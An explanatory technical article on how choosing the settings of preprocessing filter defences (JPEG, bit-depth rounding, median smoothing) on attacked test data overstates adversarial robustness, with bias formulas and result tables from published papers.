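# Tuning a defence's settings on attacked data: how the choice of filter parameters can overstate robustness

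## What a filter defence is and what its settings do

A filter defence, or preprocessing defence, is a transformation or check that a developer places in front of a machine-learning model to remove or catch deliberate tampering with the model's inputs. Most published work on these defences concerns image classifiers, and most of the filters are ordinary image-processing tools such as JPEG compression, smoothing and rounding of colours. They take little compute, and the model behind them needs no retraining. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, write the arrangement as h(g(x)), where the filter g alters the image x and the classifier h receives only the result.

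Every filter has at least one adjustable parameter, such as the quality number in JPEG or the window size in smoothing. A setting is a choice of value for each of a filter's parameters. Developers often test several settings against an attack, pick the one that works best, and then report the filter's score against that same attack.

The filters are old for the field, but researchers still test them on newer models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) tried four of them on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate from 39.0% to 26.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 16.6% to 8.4% on GPT-4o.

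### Adversarial examples and the attacks that make them

An adversarial example, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, define it, is an input that an adversary designs specifically to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the use of such inputs against a deployed model an evasion attack. With images, the attacker usually starts from a picture x that the model classifies correctly as y and looks for a nearby picture x′ such that

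h(x′) ≠ y and Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here Δ measures how far the new picture is from the old one, and ε, the attack strength, caps that distance so that a person still sees the same thing. This attack is untargeted because any wrong class counts as success, whereas a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class.

Attacks fall into families according to what Δ measures. Write z for the list of pixel changes, x − x′:

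- L-infinity (L∞) attacks limit the largest change to any single pixel, max |zᵢ|. They may alter every pixel, each by a little.
- L2 attacks limit the total change as a straight-line distance, √(Σ zᵢ²).
- L0 attacks limit how many pixels change, and leave the size of each change free.

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reports a large difference between L∞ and L0 attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes. One L∞ attack altered 99% of the pixels, but by at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about three of the 255 brightness steps. One L0 attack altered only 1.9% of the pixels, roughly 20 out of 1,024, by as much as 0.65.

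Six attacks recur in the literature on filters. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM, L∞) moves every pixel by ε in a single step, in the direction that raises the classifier's loss ℓ: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(x, y)). Iterative FGSM, or the basic iterative method (BIM), repeats this in smaller steps and clips the result to stay within ε of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same but starts from a random point. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which has L∞, L2 and L0 versions, looks for the smallest change that causes a wrong answer. It does this by minimising the sum of two terms, one for the size of the change and one for the classifier's output. DeepFool (L2) treats the boundary between classes as flat and moves the image just across the nearest part of it. The Jacobian saliency map approach (JSMA, L0) heavily changes the few pixels that most influence a chosen wrong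 class.

Some attacks test a defence harder than others. FGSM was introduced to demonstrate a weakness in neural networks, and Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it alone.

### How four filters work

**Bit-depth reduction** rounds colours. An ordinary greyscale pixel has 8 bits and so 256 possible values. To reduce it to i bits, the filter takes the pixel's value v on a scale from 0 to 1 and computes

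v′ = round(v × (2ⁱ − 1)) / (2ⁱ − 1).

The setting, i, is the number of bits kept per colour channel. At 4 bits, 16 levels remain, 17 brightness steps apart. Suppose an attacker adds 4 steps to every pixel. A pixel at 100 and its altered version at 104 both round to 102, so the filter removes the change. A pixel at 110 also rounds to 102, but its altered version at 114 rounds to 119, so the filter turns a change of 4 into a change of 17. If pixel values are spread evenly, the attack pushes about 4 in 17 pixels (24%) across a rounding boundary. At 5 bits, the levels are only 8.2 steps apart and about half the pixels cross one. At 1 bit, fewer than 2% cross, but each pixel in a colour photograph can take only eight colours, down from about 16 million.

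**Median smoothing** slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels in the window. The setting is the window's size, typically 2×2 or 3×3. The filter removes a lone black or white dot among similar neighbours because an outlier hardly changes the median. A large enough window also removes thin lines, and one the size of the whole image would leave practically a single colour.

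**JPEG compression** works on patterns instead of single pixels. *SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) describes four steps: convert the image to brightness and colour channels; store the colour channels at lower resolution; turn each 8×8 block into a set of frequencies, from smooth gradients to fine texture; and round those frequencies according to a table. The quality setting, from 1 to 100, determines the table. Lower quality means coarser rounding, which most affects fine texture, and this texture tends to contain much of an adversarial change.

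**Non-local means** finds patches elsewhere in the image that resemble the patch around a pixel and averages them, so that random noise cancels while repeated structure stays. Its three parameters are the width of the search area, the width of a patch and the filter strength. Xu and colleagues write "11-3-4" for an 11×11 search area, 3×3 patches and strength 4. According to the documentation of OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, a higher strength removes noise better but also removes image detail.

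Rounding handles many tiny changes but can do little about a pixel that has jumped from dark to light, while a median filter handles such jumps well if they are scattered. Developers who test against different kinds of attack may therefore choose different settings, or even different filters.

A filter can also serve as a detector. Xu and colleagues run the model on the image before and after filtering, add up the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities (a score from 0 to 2), and reject the image if the score exceeds a threshold. The threshold is one more setting, and it affects the false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs that the detector wrongly flags.

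### Measuring a filter

Clean data are inputs that no attacker has altered, and clean accuracy is the share of them that the defended model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets right. It depends on the attack and the attack's strength, so a figure reported without both is close to meaningless.

Some papers give the attack's success rate instead of the model's accuracy on attacked images, and the two do not always add up to 100%. When Xu and colleagues ran JSMA on handwritten digits, with the least likely digit as the target, the attack succeeded on 48% of the images and the undefended model got 40% right. The model classified the other 12% as a wrong digit other than the target.

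The distinction between static and adaptive attacks matters more than any of these. An attacker computes a static attack without regard to the filter, typically on the model alone, and designs or recomputes an adaptive attack against the filter and its chosen setting. Xu and colleagues give an example for 1-bit rounding, which turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every pixel above it white. An attacker can set every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51, so that a person sees a plain grey square but the model behind the filter receives whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Their detector would catch this easily, since filtering changes the image so much. More commonly, the attacker runs a standard method such as PGD through the filter and model together, replacing any rounding step that would block the gradient with a smooth approximation.

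How much this matters varies by case, but it is rarely negligible. In *DRIFT*, Tae and Lee (2026) attacked a robot-control model in simulation by pasting a small digital patch into the images from the robot's wrist camera. JPEG compression at quality 50 held the static attack to a 2% success rate. When they recomputed the patch with the compression included, success rose to 28.7%, still well below the patch's success rate without a filter. Carlini and colleagues regard an evaluation against static attacks alone as "of very limited utility".

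Published labels can obscure which kind of attack produced a result. NIST reserves "black-box" for attackers with little or no knowledge of the system, but some papers on filters use "black-box" or "gray-box" for a static attack, in which the attacker has the complete classifier but does not know about the filter.

### Why somebody has to choose

Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, tested JPEG compression at eight quality settings against the iterative FGSM attack, which could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 steps. The table below gives their results for a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier, on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection. Bits per pixel, which they measured on a separate sample of ImageNet images, is the amount of data left after compression.

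| JPEG quality | Bits per pixel | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, static attack (%) | Robust accuracy, adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 3.80 | 99.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 75 | 1.65 | 99.9 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 1.14 | 99.9 | 15.9 | 3.1 |
| 35 | 0.94 | 99.9 | 32.9 | 3.9 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 99.8 | 56.1 | 3.7 |
| 15 | 0.59 | 99.6 | 84.5 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 99.2 | 92.5 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 94.0 | 91.1 | 4.2 |

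Stronger compression removes more of the static attack down to quality 10. At quality 5, it damages the picture enough that clean accuracy drops by 5.2 points. Robust accuracy drops too, because a model that cannot recognise the clean image will seldom recognise the attacked one. Coarser rounding removes fine texture whether it comes from the attack or from the image itself, such as a cat's fur. The trade-off probably looks better here because the test uses only ten easy classes. On ImageNet's thousand classes, Das and colleagues lost about seven points of clean accuracy between quality 100 and quality 20.

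Depending on the setting, the static score varies from 1.2% to 92.5%, a range of 91.3 points, while the adaptive score varies by 3.0 points.

### The common tuning loop

The standard precaution in machine learning when choosing settings like these is to split the data into three parts: training data, from which the model learns; validation data, on which developers compare settings; and test data, which they keep back for a single final score. The *Cross-validation* guide for scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, explains that if developers adjust settings until the test score looks best, knowledge of the test set can "leak" into the model, and the score stops measuring how the model will do on new data.

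Tuning a filter often goes like this instead:

1. Take a trained model and a set of test images, and run one or more attacks on the model with no filter in place.
2. List the candidate settings, say eight JPEG qualities.
3. Pass the attacked images through the filter at each setting and record the robust accuracy. A careful developer records clean accuracy as well.
4. Keep the best setting according to some selection rule, the procedure for picking one candidate. The rule may be as simple as taking the highest robust accuracy.
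5. Report the robust accuracy of that setting, on those images and against those attacks, as the result for the defence.

The loop is popular in large part because it reuses the attacked images from step 1 for every setting, so a sweep adds almost no computing time. An adaptive attack has to be recomputed for each setting. The L∞ version of CW took Xu and colleagues 225 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, or a little over six hours for 100 images. Repeating that for eight settings would take 50 hours, even if including the filter added no time.

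Räber and colleagues followed a milder version of the loop. They chose JPEG quality 25 after looking at the sweep, citing its good performance under attack, its small effect on clean accuracy and its use in earlier work. Their choice wasn't based on the top score alone, since quality 10 would have given the vision transformer 92.5% instead of 56.1%. For ResNet50, an older classifier, quality 25 had the highest static score in the sweep at this attack strength, 98.5%, and the paper's main results give the same figure for JPEG against that attack. Those results also cover other attacks and adaptive versions, including an adaptive score of 21.0% for ResNet50, so readers can see how much the static score overstates robustness, whereas many readers of defence papers are given only a static score.

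The number from step 5 is the best of several tries on data the developer has already seen. It could be lower on new images, against an attack that was not used to choose the setting.

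## Three ways the test leaks into the setting

R(s, a) is the true robust accuracy of setting s under attack a, where an attack is a method at a particular strength. Iterative FGSM at 4 brightness steps and iterative FGSM at 8 are therefore two attacks. A developer could learn R only from an unlimited supply of images, and a test on n images gives an estimate of it. In the tuning loop, the developer tests K settings against a static attack a₀ and reports the highest estimate of R(s, a₀).

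Someone who deploys the filter needs a different number, because the images will be new, the attack may be of another kind, and the attacker may know the filter's setting. Each of these differences can make the reported figure too high, and each needs its own remedy. Reusing the tuning images for the test usually adds a point or two at most, while an attacker who knows the setting can sometimes remove nearly all of the reported robustness.

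### The same images

Suppose eight JPEG quality settings all have a true robust accuracy of 60%. On 100 images, luck alone might give one setting 55% and another 67%, and a developer who keeps the top-scoring setting reports 67%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists this as "biased parameter selection", one of ten common pitfalls.

The top score is always at least as high as the truly best setting's score, so on average it is at least that setting's true value. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) proves this formally and shows that the average top score equals the true value only if the truly best setting is certain to get the top score.

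The size of the bias follows in three steps if all K settings have the same true robust accuracy p:

1. Each score is an average over n images that the model gets right with probability p. Its standard deviation is σ = √(p(1 − p)/n).
2. With 100 images or more, the score is roughly normal, so setting k scores about p + σZₖ, where Zₖ is a standard normal variable.
3. The top score is therefore p + σ · max(Z₁, …, Z_K). If the Zₖ are independent, the expected value of that maximum is a constant, c(K), which depends only on K.

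This gives

bias ≈ c(K) · √(p(1 − p)/n).

The constant is c(K) = K ∫ x Φ(x)^(K−1) φ(x) dx, where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. It is a special case of an integral in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For example, c(2) = 0.56, c(8) = 1.42 and c(20) = 1.87.

For p = 0.6 and 100 images, σ = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 points. With K = 8, the bias is 1.42σ, or 7.0 points. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

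| Images tested | Bias with 2 settings (points) | With 8 settings | With 20 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

The number of images affects the bias much more than the number of settings does. Going from 8 settings to 20 raises the bias by about a third, while going from 1,000 images to 100 more than triples it. Few people will run slow attacks such as CW on 10,000 images, so developers who use them tend to end up closer to the top row.

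These figures assume independent errors, as if the developer drew new images for every setting. In practice, all the settings get the same images. If the sample happens to contain many unusual pictures, all eight scores drop together, and this gives no setting an advantage over the others. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two settings. Each error then splits into a shared part with variance ρσ² and a separate part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part adds the same amount to every score and averages out to zero. Only the separate part can inflate the maximum, and its standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ), so

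bias ≈ c(K) · √(1 − ρ) · √(p(1 − p)/n).

A developer can estimate ρ from d, the share of images that exactly one of two settings classifies correctly. If both settings have robust accuracy p, then d = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). For example, if d = 0.12 for two JPEG qualities and p = 0.6, then 1 − ρ = 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. With eight settings and 1,000 images, this correlation halves the bias from 2.2 points to 1.1.

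Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this reduction in their own program, which searches for the best model for a table of data and had been choosing on the test rows. A rough upper bound that ignored the sharing of rows came to 1.30 points of accuracy. The bias they measured was 0.27 points at the largest search size and 0.11 with two candidates. They attribute the gap between the bound and the measured bias to shared rows, although they concede that the two are not quite the same quantity. The measured bias is an average across datasets. Choosing on test data made no difference on two thirds of them and added 3.25 points on one.

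The formula also assumes that all the settings are equally good. If one is clearly better, luck has less effect on which setting wins. Decision analysts call the general tendency to overestimate the winner the optimizer's curse, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give its size for three options. The winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they are two apart. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) similarly concludes that, for models that share test data, the bias builds up while the candidates are close and becomes negligible once one of them leads.

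In the JPEG sweep by Räber and colleagues, the vision transformer's top static score was 92.5%, at quality 10, and only quality 5, at 91.1%, came within eight points of it. Luck in the choice of images explains almost none of the 92.5%. Even if the two settings were truly equal, their errors were independent and the test had only 1,000 images, the bias from picking the higher score would be 0.56 × √(0.925 × 0.075/1,000), or about half a point.

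Direct measurements mostly show that the effect is small. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on unattacked data. In each run they compared 30 candidates, picked one by its validation score and one by its test score, and measured the gap between the two on the test data. On CIFAR-10 the average gap was between 0.08 and 0.18 points, depending on the type of model. On RTE, a language task with fewer than 3,000 examples, it was between 1.3 and 2.8 points. When they scored the selected CIFAR-10 models again on 2,000 new images, the advantage of those picked by test score was indistinguishable from noise.

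When they tuned every model on the test data, only 2 of 40 models changed rank, but when they tuned one model on the test data and the others on validation data, 18 of 40 did. So a comparison of filters that were all tuned on the same test images may still rank them correctly, but a filter tuned on test images has an unfair advantage over one whose settings came from elsewhere.

A much worse case comes from intrusion detection, where programs search a computer's activity records for signs of an attack. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, took 160 trained detectors, each saved at seven points in training, and compared the version that scored best on the test attacks with the final version. Using the final version lowered the average score by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the order of the detectors stayed the same. To check whether the test-chosen versions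 were better simply because they came from an earlier stage of training, Moon and colleagues chose each detector's version by the average score of the other 39 in its group. Most of the advantage disappeared, suggesting that the stage of training explained little of it.

The small number of attacks is probably a large part of the reason. One set of labels marks only 46 attack targets among 357,173 items. The formula depends on the number of independent trials, which can be far smaller than the number of records. A filter developer runs the same risk with an attack that pastes the same patch into every image, since 1,000 images then contain only one attack.

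The standard remedy is to choose the setting on validation images and report the score on test images. This works only if the test images have no influence on the choice. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) says that what matters is how a developer uses a dataset, not what it is called.

### The same attack

If the developer does all this properly, the new score is a fair estimate of R(s, a₀) for the chosen setting s, but it could still be a poor guide to R(s, a₁) for another attack a₁. More images will not help, because the setting suits the kind of change a₀ makes, such as many tiny changes or a few large ones.

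Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, give an unusually clear example, although their settings control a model's training rather than a filter. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier at 15 learning rates, which set the size of the steps by which training adjusts the model, and attacked it in two ways. A transfer attack computes an altered image on other models and relies on it also fooling this one. A query attack repeatedly submits altered images to the model itself and uses its outputs to improve them, here with at most 500 queries. Each test used 1,000 images. Four of the learning rates show the pattern.

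| Learning rate | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, transfer attack (%) | Robust accuracy, query attack (%) | Lower of the two (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 84 | 49 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.0008 | 87 | 39 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.08 | 95 | 0 | 29 | 0 |

With per-attack tuning, a developer would pick the best learning rate for each attack and report accuracies of 49% and 29%. No model in the experiment gets at least 29% right under both attacks, although a reader would conclude from the report that the model does. With a single learning rate, the highest accuracy achieved under both attacks is 21%. A developer who tuned only on the query attack would choose a learning rate of 0.08 and report 29%, but the deployed model would get almost nothing right under the transfer attack.

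The same thing holds for any table of settings and attacks:

minₐ maxₛ R(s, a) ≥ maxₛ minₐ R(s, a).

To prove it, pick any setting s′ and any attack a′. The best score against a′ is at least the score of s′ against a′, which in turn is at least the worst score of s′:

maxₛ R(s, a′) ≥ R(s′, a′) ≥ minₐ R(s′, a).

This is true for every pair, including the a′ that makes the left end smallest and the s′ that makes the right end largest, which gives the inequality.

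On the left-hand side, the attacker commits to an attack first, and the defender then picks the best setting against it. On the right-hand side, the defender fixes a setting first, and the attacker then picks the most damaging attack against it. A deployed filter usually has one setting, chosen before the attack, so the right-hand side is the most it can guarantee. When the setting is tuned separately for each attack, the lowest figure in the results table is the left-hand side. In the example, the left-hand side is 29% and the right-hand side is 21%.

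A gap can appear only if different settings are best against different attacks. If one setting, s*, is best against every attack, its worst score is minₐ R(s*, a) = minₐ maxₛ R(s, a). The highest worst score of any fixed setting, maxₛ minₐ R(s, a), is at least as large as the worst score of s*. Since it can't exceed minₐ maxₛ R(s, a), the two are equal.

The converse doesn't hold. Suppose setting 1 scores 60% against attack A and 90% against attack B, while setting 2 scores 50% and 95%. The best setting depends on the attack, yet both sides of the inequality equal 60%, because A is the harder attack at either setting and setting 1 is better against it. Per-attack tuning would still inflate the average, from 75% for the best single setting to (60 + 95)/2 = 77.5%. It inflates the average whenever no single setting is best against every attack.

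Luck alone is unlikely to explain the whole 8-point gap between 29% and 21%, because the standard error of a score near 25% on 1,000 images is about 1.4 points. Some of the 29% does look lucky, since the two learning rates on either side of 0.08 both scored 26%, so the real gap may be closer to five points. The drop from 29% to 0% is far too large to be sampling error.

The gap also depends on which settings the developer tries. Zimmer and Karame tried 100 combinations of the learning rate and three other training parameters, judging each model by the lower of its scores against the two attacks. They found one that scored 51% against the transfer attack and 30% against the query attack. These scores may be slightly too high because they come from the search itself, but a wider search evidently can find a setting that does well against both attacks. Judging each setting by its worst score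 also puts the choices in the right order, since the attack is chosen after the setting, but it doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks that weren't tested.

### The same attacker

So far, the developer has picked the attack from a list. A real attacker can wait for the finished filter and use an adaptive attack, a(s), against its setting s. The tuning loop measures R(s, a₀), where a₀ existed before the developer chose s, but a deployed filter may have to withstand a(s).

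Carlini and colleagues tell developers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, a rule that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs' principle. They allow small secrets, such as a cryptographic key, if the defender can easily replace them and the attacker can't extract them by querying the system. A filter's setting is a poor secret by this standard, because switching to another JPEG quality changes the model's clean accuracy, and an attacker who can't tell which of eight qualities is in use can prepare for all eight.

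A filter at a known setting removes some changes and passes others, so a recomputed attack can get through by using the changes that pass. Against JPEG, for example, the attacker can look for a pattern broader than the fine texture that compression removes. In the sweep by Räber and colleagues, the setting with the highest static score for the vision transformer also had the highest adaptive score, but this hardly matters because all eight adaptive scores were below 5%.

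One could treat this as a version of the same-attack error. The attacks recomputed against quality 75 and quality 10 are then two more attacks that a complete list would include, and the inequality applies as before. A developer who had all these attacks in the table could choose the setting with the best worst-case score. But a static sweep contains none of them, and holding out some of its attacks doesn't supply them. If a developer tunes a filter on static FGSM and tests it on static DeepFool, the test uses an attack that wasn't used in tuning, but that attack was still computed without taking the filter into account.

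### Which remedy works on which error

| Remedy | Same images | Same attack | Same attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on images that had no part in the choice | Removes the error | No effect | No effect |
| Use one setting for all reported attacks | Little effect | Ends per-attack tuning, but the setting may suit only the attacks in the table | No effect |
| Report on a held-out attack | Reduces it if the images are the same | Removes it for that attack | No effect if the held-out attack is static |
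| Recompute the attack after fixing the setting | Reduces it if the images are the same | No effect for other kinds of attack | Removes it if the recomputed attack is strong enough |
| Choose the setting on clean data alone | Removes most of it | Removes it | No effect |

The entries for reused images are only partial because an image that is hard under one attack is often hard under another. A setting that did well on these images by chance during tuning will probably keep some of that advantage when the attack changes.

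No single row addresses all three errors, but the remedies are easy to combine. A developer can choose the setting with one group of images and attacks, then run other kinds of attack against the finished filter on new images. Recomputing the attacks takes the most computation, but the developer has to do it for only one setting.

### Why adversarial training is different

Adversarial training teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on attacked images, and many researchers regard it as the strongest practical defence. If it is acceptable to fit millions of model parameters to an attack, why would it be wrong to fit a single JPEG quality setting to one?

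The difference is in the order of play. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the goal of adversarial training as

min_θ Σᵢ max_δ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, δ for the attacker's change to image xᵢ, and ℓ for the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. The attacker's maximum is inside the defender's minimum, so the attacker moves second. In practice, the training program runs PGD against the current model, adjusts the parameters to classify the results correctly, and then runs PGD again on the adjusted model. An attack that worked on an earlier version doesn't stay in the training data for long. At the end, a proper test computes the attack once more against the finished model, on new images.

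A static filter sweep fixes the attack first and then chooses the setting against it, which is the reverse of adversarial training. The filter equivalent of adversarial training would be to recompute the attack for every candidate setting before comparing the settings.

Adversarial training can still suffer from the same-attack error. Zimmer and Karame warn that a model may overfit to the kind of noise in its training examples, so recomputing one kind of attack thousands of times is little evidence that the model will resist another kind.

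Test data can also influence which version of a trained model developers keep. Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on test images often peaks partway through adversarial training and then declines. On CIFAR-10, the model's error rate under PGD was 43.2% at its lowest and 51.4% at the end of training. Developers therefore save the model at many points and keep the best one. If they use the test images to choose it, they make the same mistake as the filter developer who reports the top score of a sweep.

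Rice and colleagues measured how much this mistake changes the result. They set aside 1,000 training images, used those to decide when to stop, and got a robust error of 46.9% on the test set. The saved model that did best on the test set had 46.7%. The difference of 0.2 points is smaller than the standard error of either figure, which is about half a point on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Stopping early reduced the error by several points, and using the test set to choose when to stop reduced it by almost nothing more. The formula predicts such a small gain when the errors are highly correlated, as they probably are for models saved a few steps apart. Rice and colleagues still urge developers to use separate validation images.

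Many have done so. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) describes stopping training based on robust accuracy on held-out images as the default, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) selects its saved models by validation robust accuracy. However, held-out images don't help with the choice of attack. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) kept the version of each model that did best against the attacks it was trained on, at the same strengths. This rule is sensible for someone who knows only those attacks, but it favours those attacks over any that come later.

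## Reading one table of settings and attacks under different selection rules

Xu and colleagues tested each of their filters against each of their attacks and published every score, so a reader can apply any selection rule to the table and see what a developer following it would have reported. The table shows clearly how a choice of setting affects a score, but it is poor evidence that the filters would stop an attacker today, because the results date from 2017 and all the attacks are static. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, recomputing an attack against 4-bit rounding raised its success rate from 0% to 99%.

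Xu and colleagues used images from MNIST (28×28 greyscale handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. From each dataset, they took the first 100 test images that the undefended model classified correctly and ran up to eleven attacks on them. They ran the CW and JSMA attacks twice, once targeting the next class (a 4 for an image of a 3) and once targeting the class the model considered least likely. Each robust accuracy is therefore a count out of 100 images, with a standard error of up to 5 percentage points.

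### Handwritten digits

The table shows robust accuracy on MNIST in percent. The last column takes the highest score in each row.

| Attack | No filter | 1-bit rounding | 2×2 median | 3×3 median | Best filter for this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (L∞) | 54 | 92 | 61 | 59 | 92 |
| BIM (L∞) | 9 | 87 | 16 | 14 | 87 |
| CW L∞, next class | 0 | 100 | 70 | 43 | 100 |
| CW L∞, least likely | 0 | 100 | 55 | 46 | 100 |
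| CW L2, next class | 0 | 83 | 51 | 51 | 83 |
| CW L2, least likely | 0 | 66 | 35 | 53 | 66 |
| CW L0, next class | 0 | 0 | 39 | 67 | 67 |
| CW L0, least likely | 0 | 0 | 36 | 59 | 59 |
| JSMA (L0), next class | 27 | 50 | 62 | 82 | 82 |
| JSMA (L0), least likely | 40 | 49 | 56 | 79 | 79 |
| Average | 13.0 | 62.7 | 48.1 | 55.3 | 81.5 |
| Lowest | 0 | 0 | 16 | 14 | 59 |
| Clean accuracy | 99.43 | 99.33 | 99.28 | 98.95 | |

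A developer who tunes for each attack separately reports the last column, which averages 81.5% over the ten attacks. The best single setting, 1-bit rounding, averages 62.7%. The whole 18.8-point difference comes from the four L0 attacks, where the 3×3 median beats 1-bit rounding by 67, 59, 32 and 30 points.

The worst case suffers more. Nothing in the last column is below 59%, yet 1-bit rounding gets every image wrong under both CW L0 attacks. The highest worst score of any single setting is 16%, which the 2×2 median gets under BIM. So the two sides of the max-min inequality are 43 points apart. (The 3×3 median's worst score is only two images lower, so a worst-case rule has almost no basis for preferring one window size to the other.)

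A defender could do somewhat better by picking a filter at random for each image. Using 1-bit rounding 34% of the time and the 3×3 median otherwise gives about 39% against both BIM and the harder of the CW L0 attacks, and more against everything else. No other mix of these three filters has a higher worst score. This is well above 16%, but 20 points below what per-attack tuning appears to offer. The 39% figure also assumes that the attacker ignores the filters altogether.

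Little of this is due to luck in the choice of images, because every winning filter leads by at least 13 points and most lead by more than 20. The smallest lead is for 1-bit rounding under the least-likely version of CW L2.

These differences come from the kind of change each attack makes. FGSM and BIM altered just over half the pixels, by at most 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most pixels in a digit image are close to pure black or pure white, and a black pixel raised to 0.30 still rounds to black. The CW L0 attacks altered only 5 or 6% of the pixels, roughly 37 to 47 out of 784, but by almost the full range. Those changes survive rounding, but a median filter removes most of them. A median filter does badly when half the pixels have changed, because a pixel's neighbours are then likely to have changed too.

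A developer who tests with only one family of attacks won't see how the chosen setting performs on the others. Tuning on the four L∞ attacks leads the developer to pick 1-bit rounding, which averages (92 + 87 + 100 + 100)/4 = 94.75% on them. On the L0 attacks it averages (0 + 0 + 50 + 49)/4 = 24.75%, which is 70 points lower. A developer who tunes on the L0 attacks picks the 3×3 median, which averages 71.75% on them and 40.5% on the L∞ attacks.

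Using one setting for the whole table doesn't fully solve the problem, because the average depends on the mix of attacks in the table. With only L∞ and L0 attacks, and a share w of L0 attacks, 1-bit rounding averages 94.75 − 70w and the 3×3 median averages 40.5 + 31.25w. The two averages are equal at w = 0.54. Above that share, the median becomes the "best single setting", with no change in any filter or any score. Nobody deploying a filter knows what mix of attacks it will face, so a plain average partly reflects the choice of attacks in the table.

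The strength of the attack matters as well as its family. In an earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) tested only the 2×2 median filter, because preliminary results had shown it to be almost always the best against CW attacks. They then reported its scores against the same family of attacks, as is common when tuning a defence. On MNIST, with the next class as the target, accuracy with the filter was 94% under the L∞ version, 88% under L2 and 76% under L0. For the later paper, they adjusted the attacks to make the model more confident in its wrong answers, and accuracy with the same filter fell to 70%, 51% and 39%.

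The 2×2 median's ranking changed too. Over the six CW attacks in the later table, it averages 47.7%, behind the 3×3 median at 53.2% and 1-bit rounding at 58.2%. The two experiments used slightly different images and may have used different models, though clean accuracy was about 99.5% in both. Still, it is hard to attribute a drop of 24 to 37 points to anything but the stronger attacks.

Other developers noticed early on that the best setting varies by attack. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018), which introduced a filter that replaces random pixels with others from nearby, also attributes this to the different kinds of noise produced by attacks that minimise different distances. It therefore uses a single setting against every attack, chosen on 300 images that were not used in the reported results. That setting can still favour the attacks used to choose it.

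### Colour photographs

On CIFAR-10, the same rules give almost the same answer. The table averages scores within each attack family. The non-local means filter has the 11-3-4 setting.

| Setting | Clean accuracy (%) | Points lost | L∞ attacks (%) | L2 attacks (%) | L0 attacks (%) | All eleven (%) | Lowest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 94.84 | | 5.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0 |
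| 5-bit rounding | 94.55 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 42.3 | 9.5 | 20.5 | 0 |
| 4-bit rounding | 93.11 | 1.73 | 48.3 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 44.8 | 7 |
| Non-local means | 91.18 | 3.66 | 59.3 | 82.7 | 24.5 | 53.0 | 11 |
| 2×2 median | 89.29 | 5.55 | 66.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 38 |

The 2×2 median has the top score against every attack except the least-likely version of CW L2, one of the eleven, where non-local means gets 88% and the median 83%. Per-attack tuning therefore raises the average only from 77.3% to 77.7%. That gain may be luck, because a lead of five images out of 100 is only about one standard error. Per-attack tuning doesn't change the worst score, which is 38% under FGSM. A developer who tuned on any one of the three attack families would also have chosen the median.

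The difference from MNIST comes from how far the chosen setting falls short on the attacks where another setting is better. On MNIST, the shortfalls of 1-bit rounding add up to 188 points over ten attacks, while on CIFAR-10 those of the median filter add up to 5 points over eleven. The number of settings doesn't explain the difference, since CIFAR-10 has four and MNIST has three.

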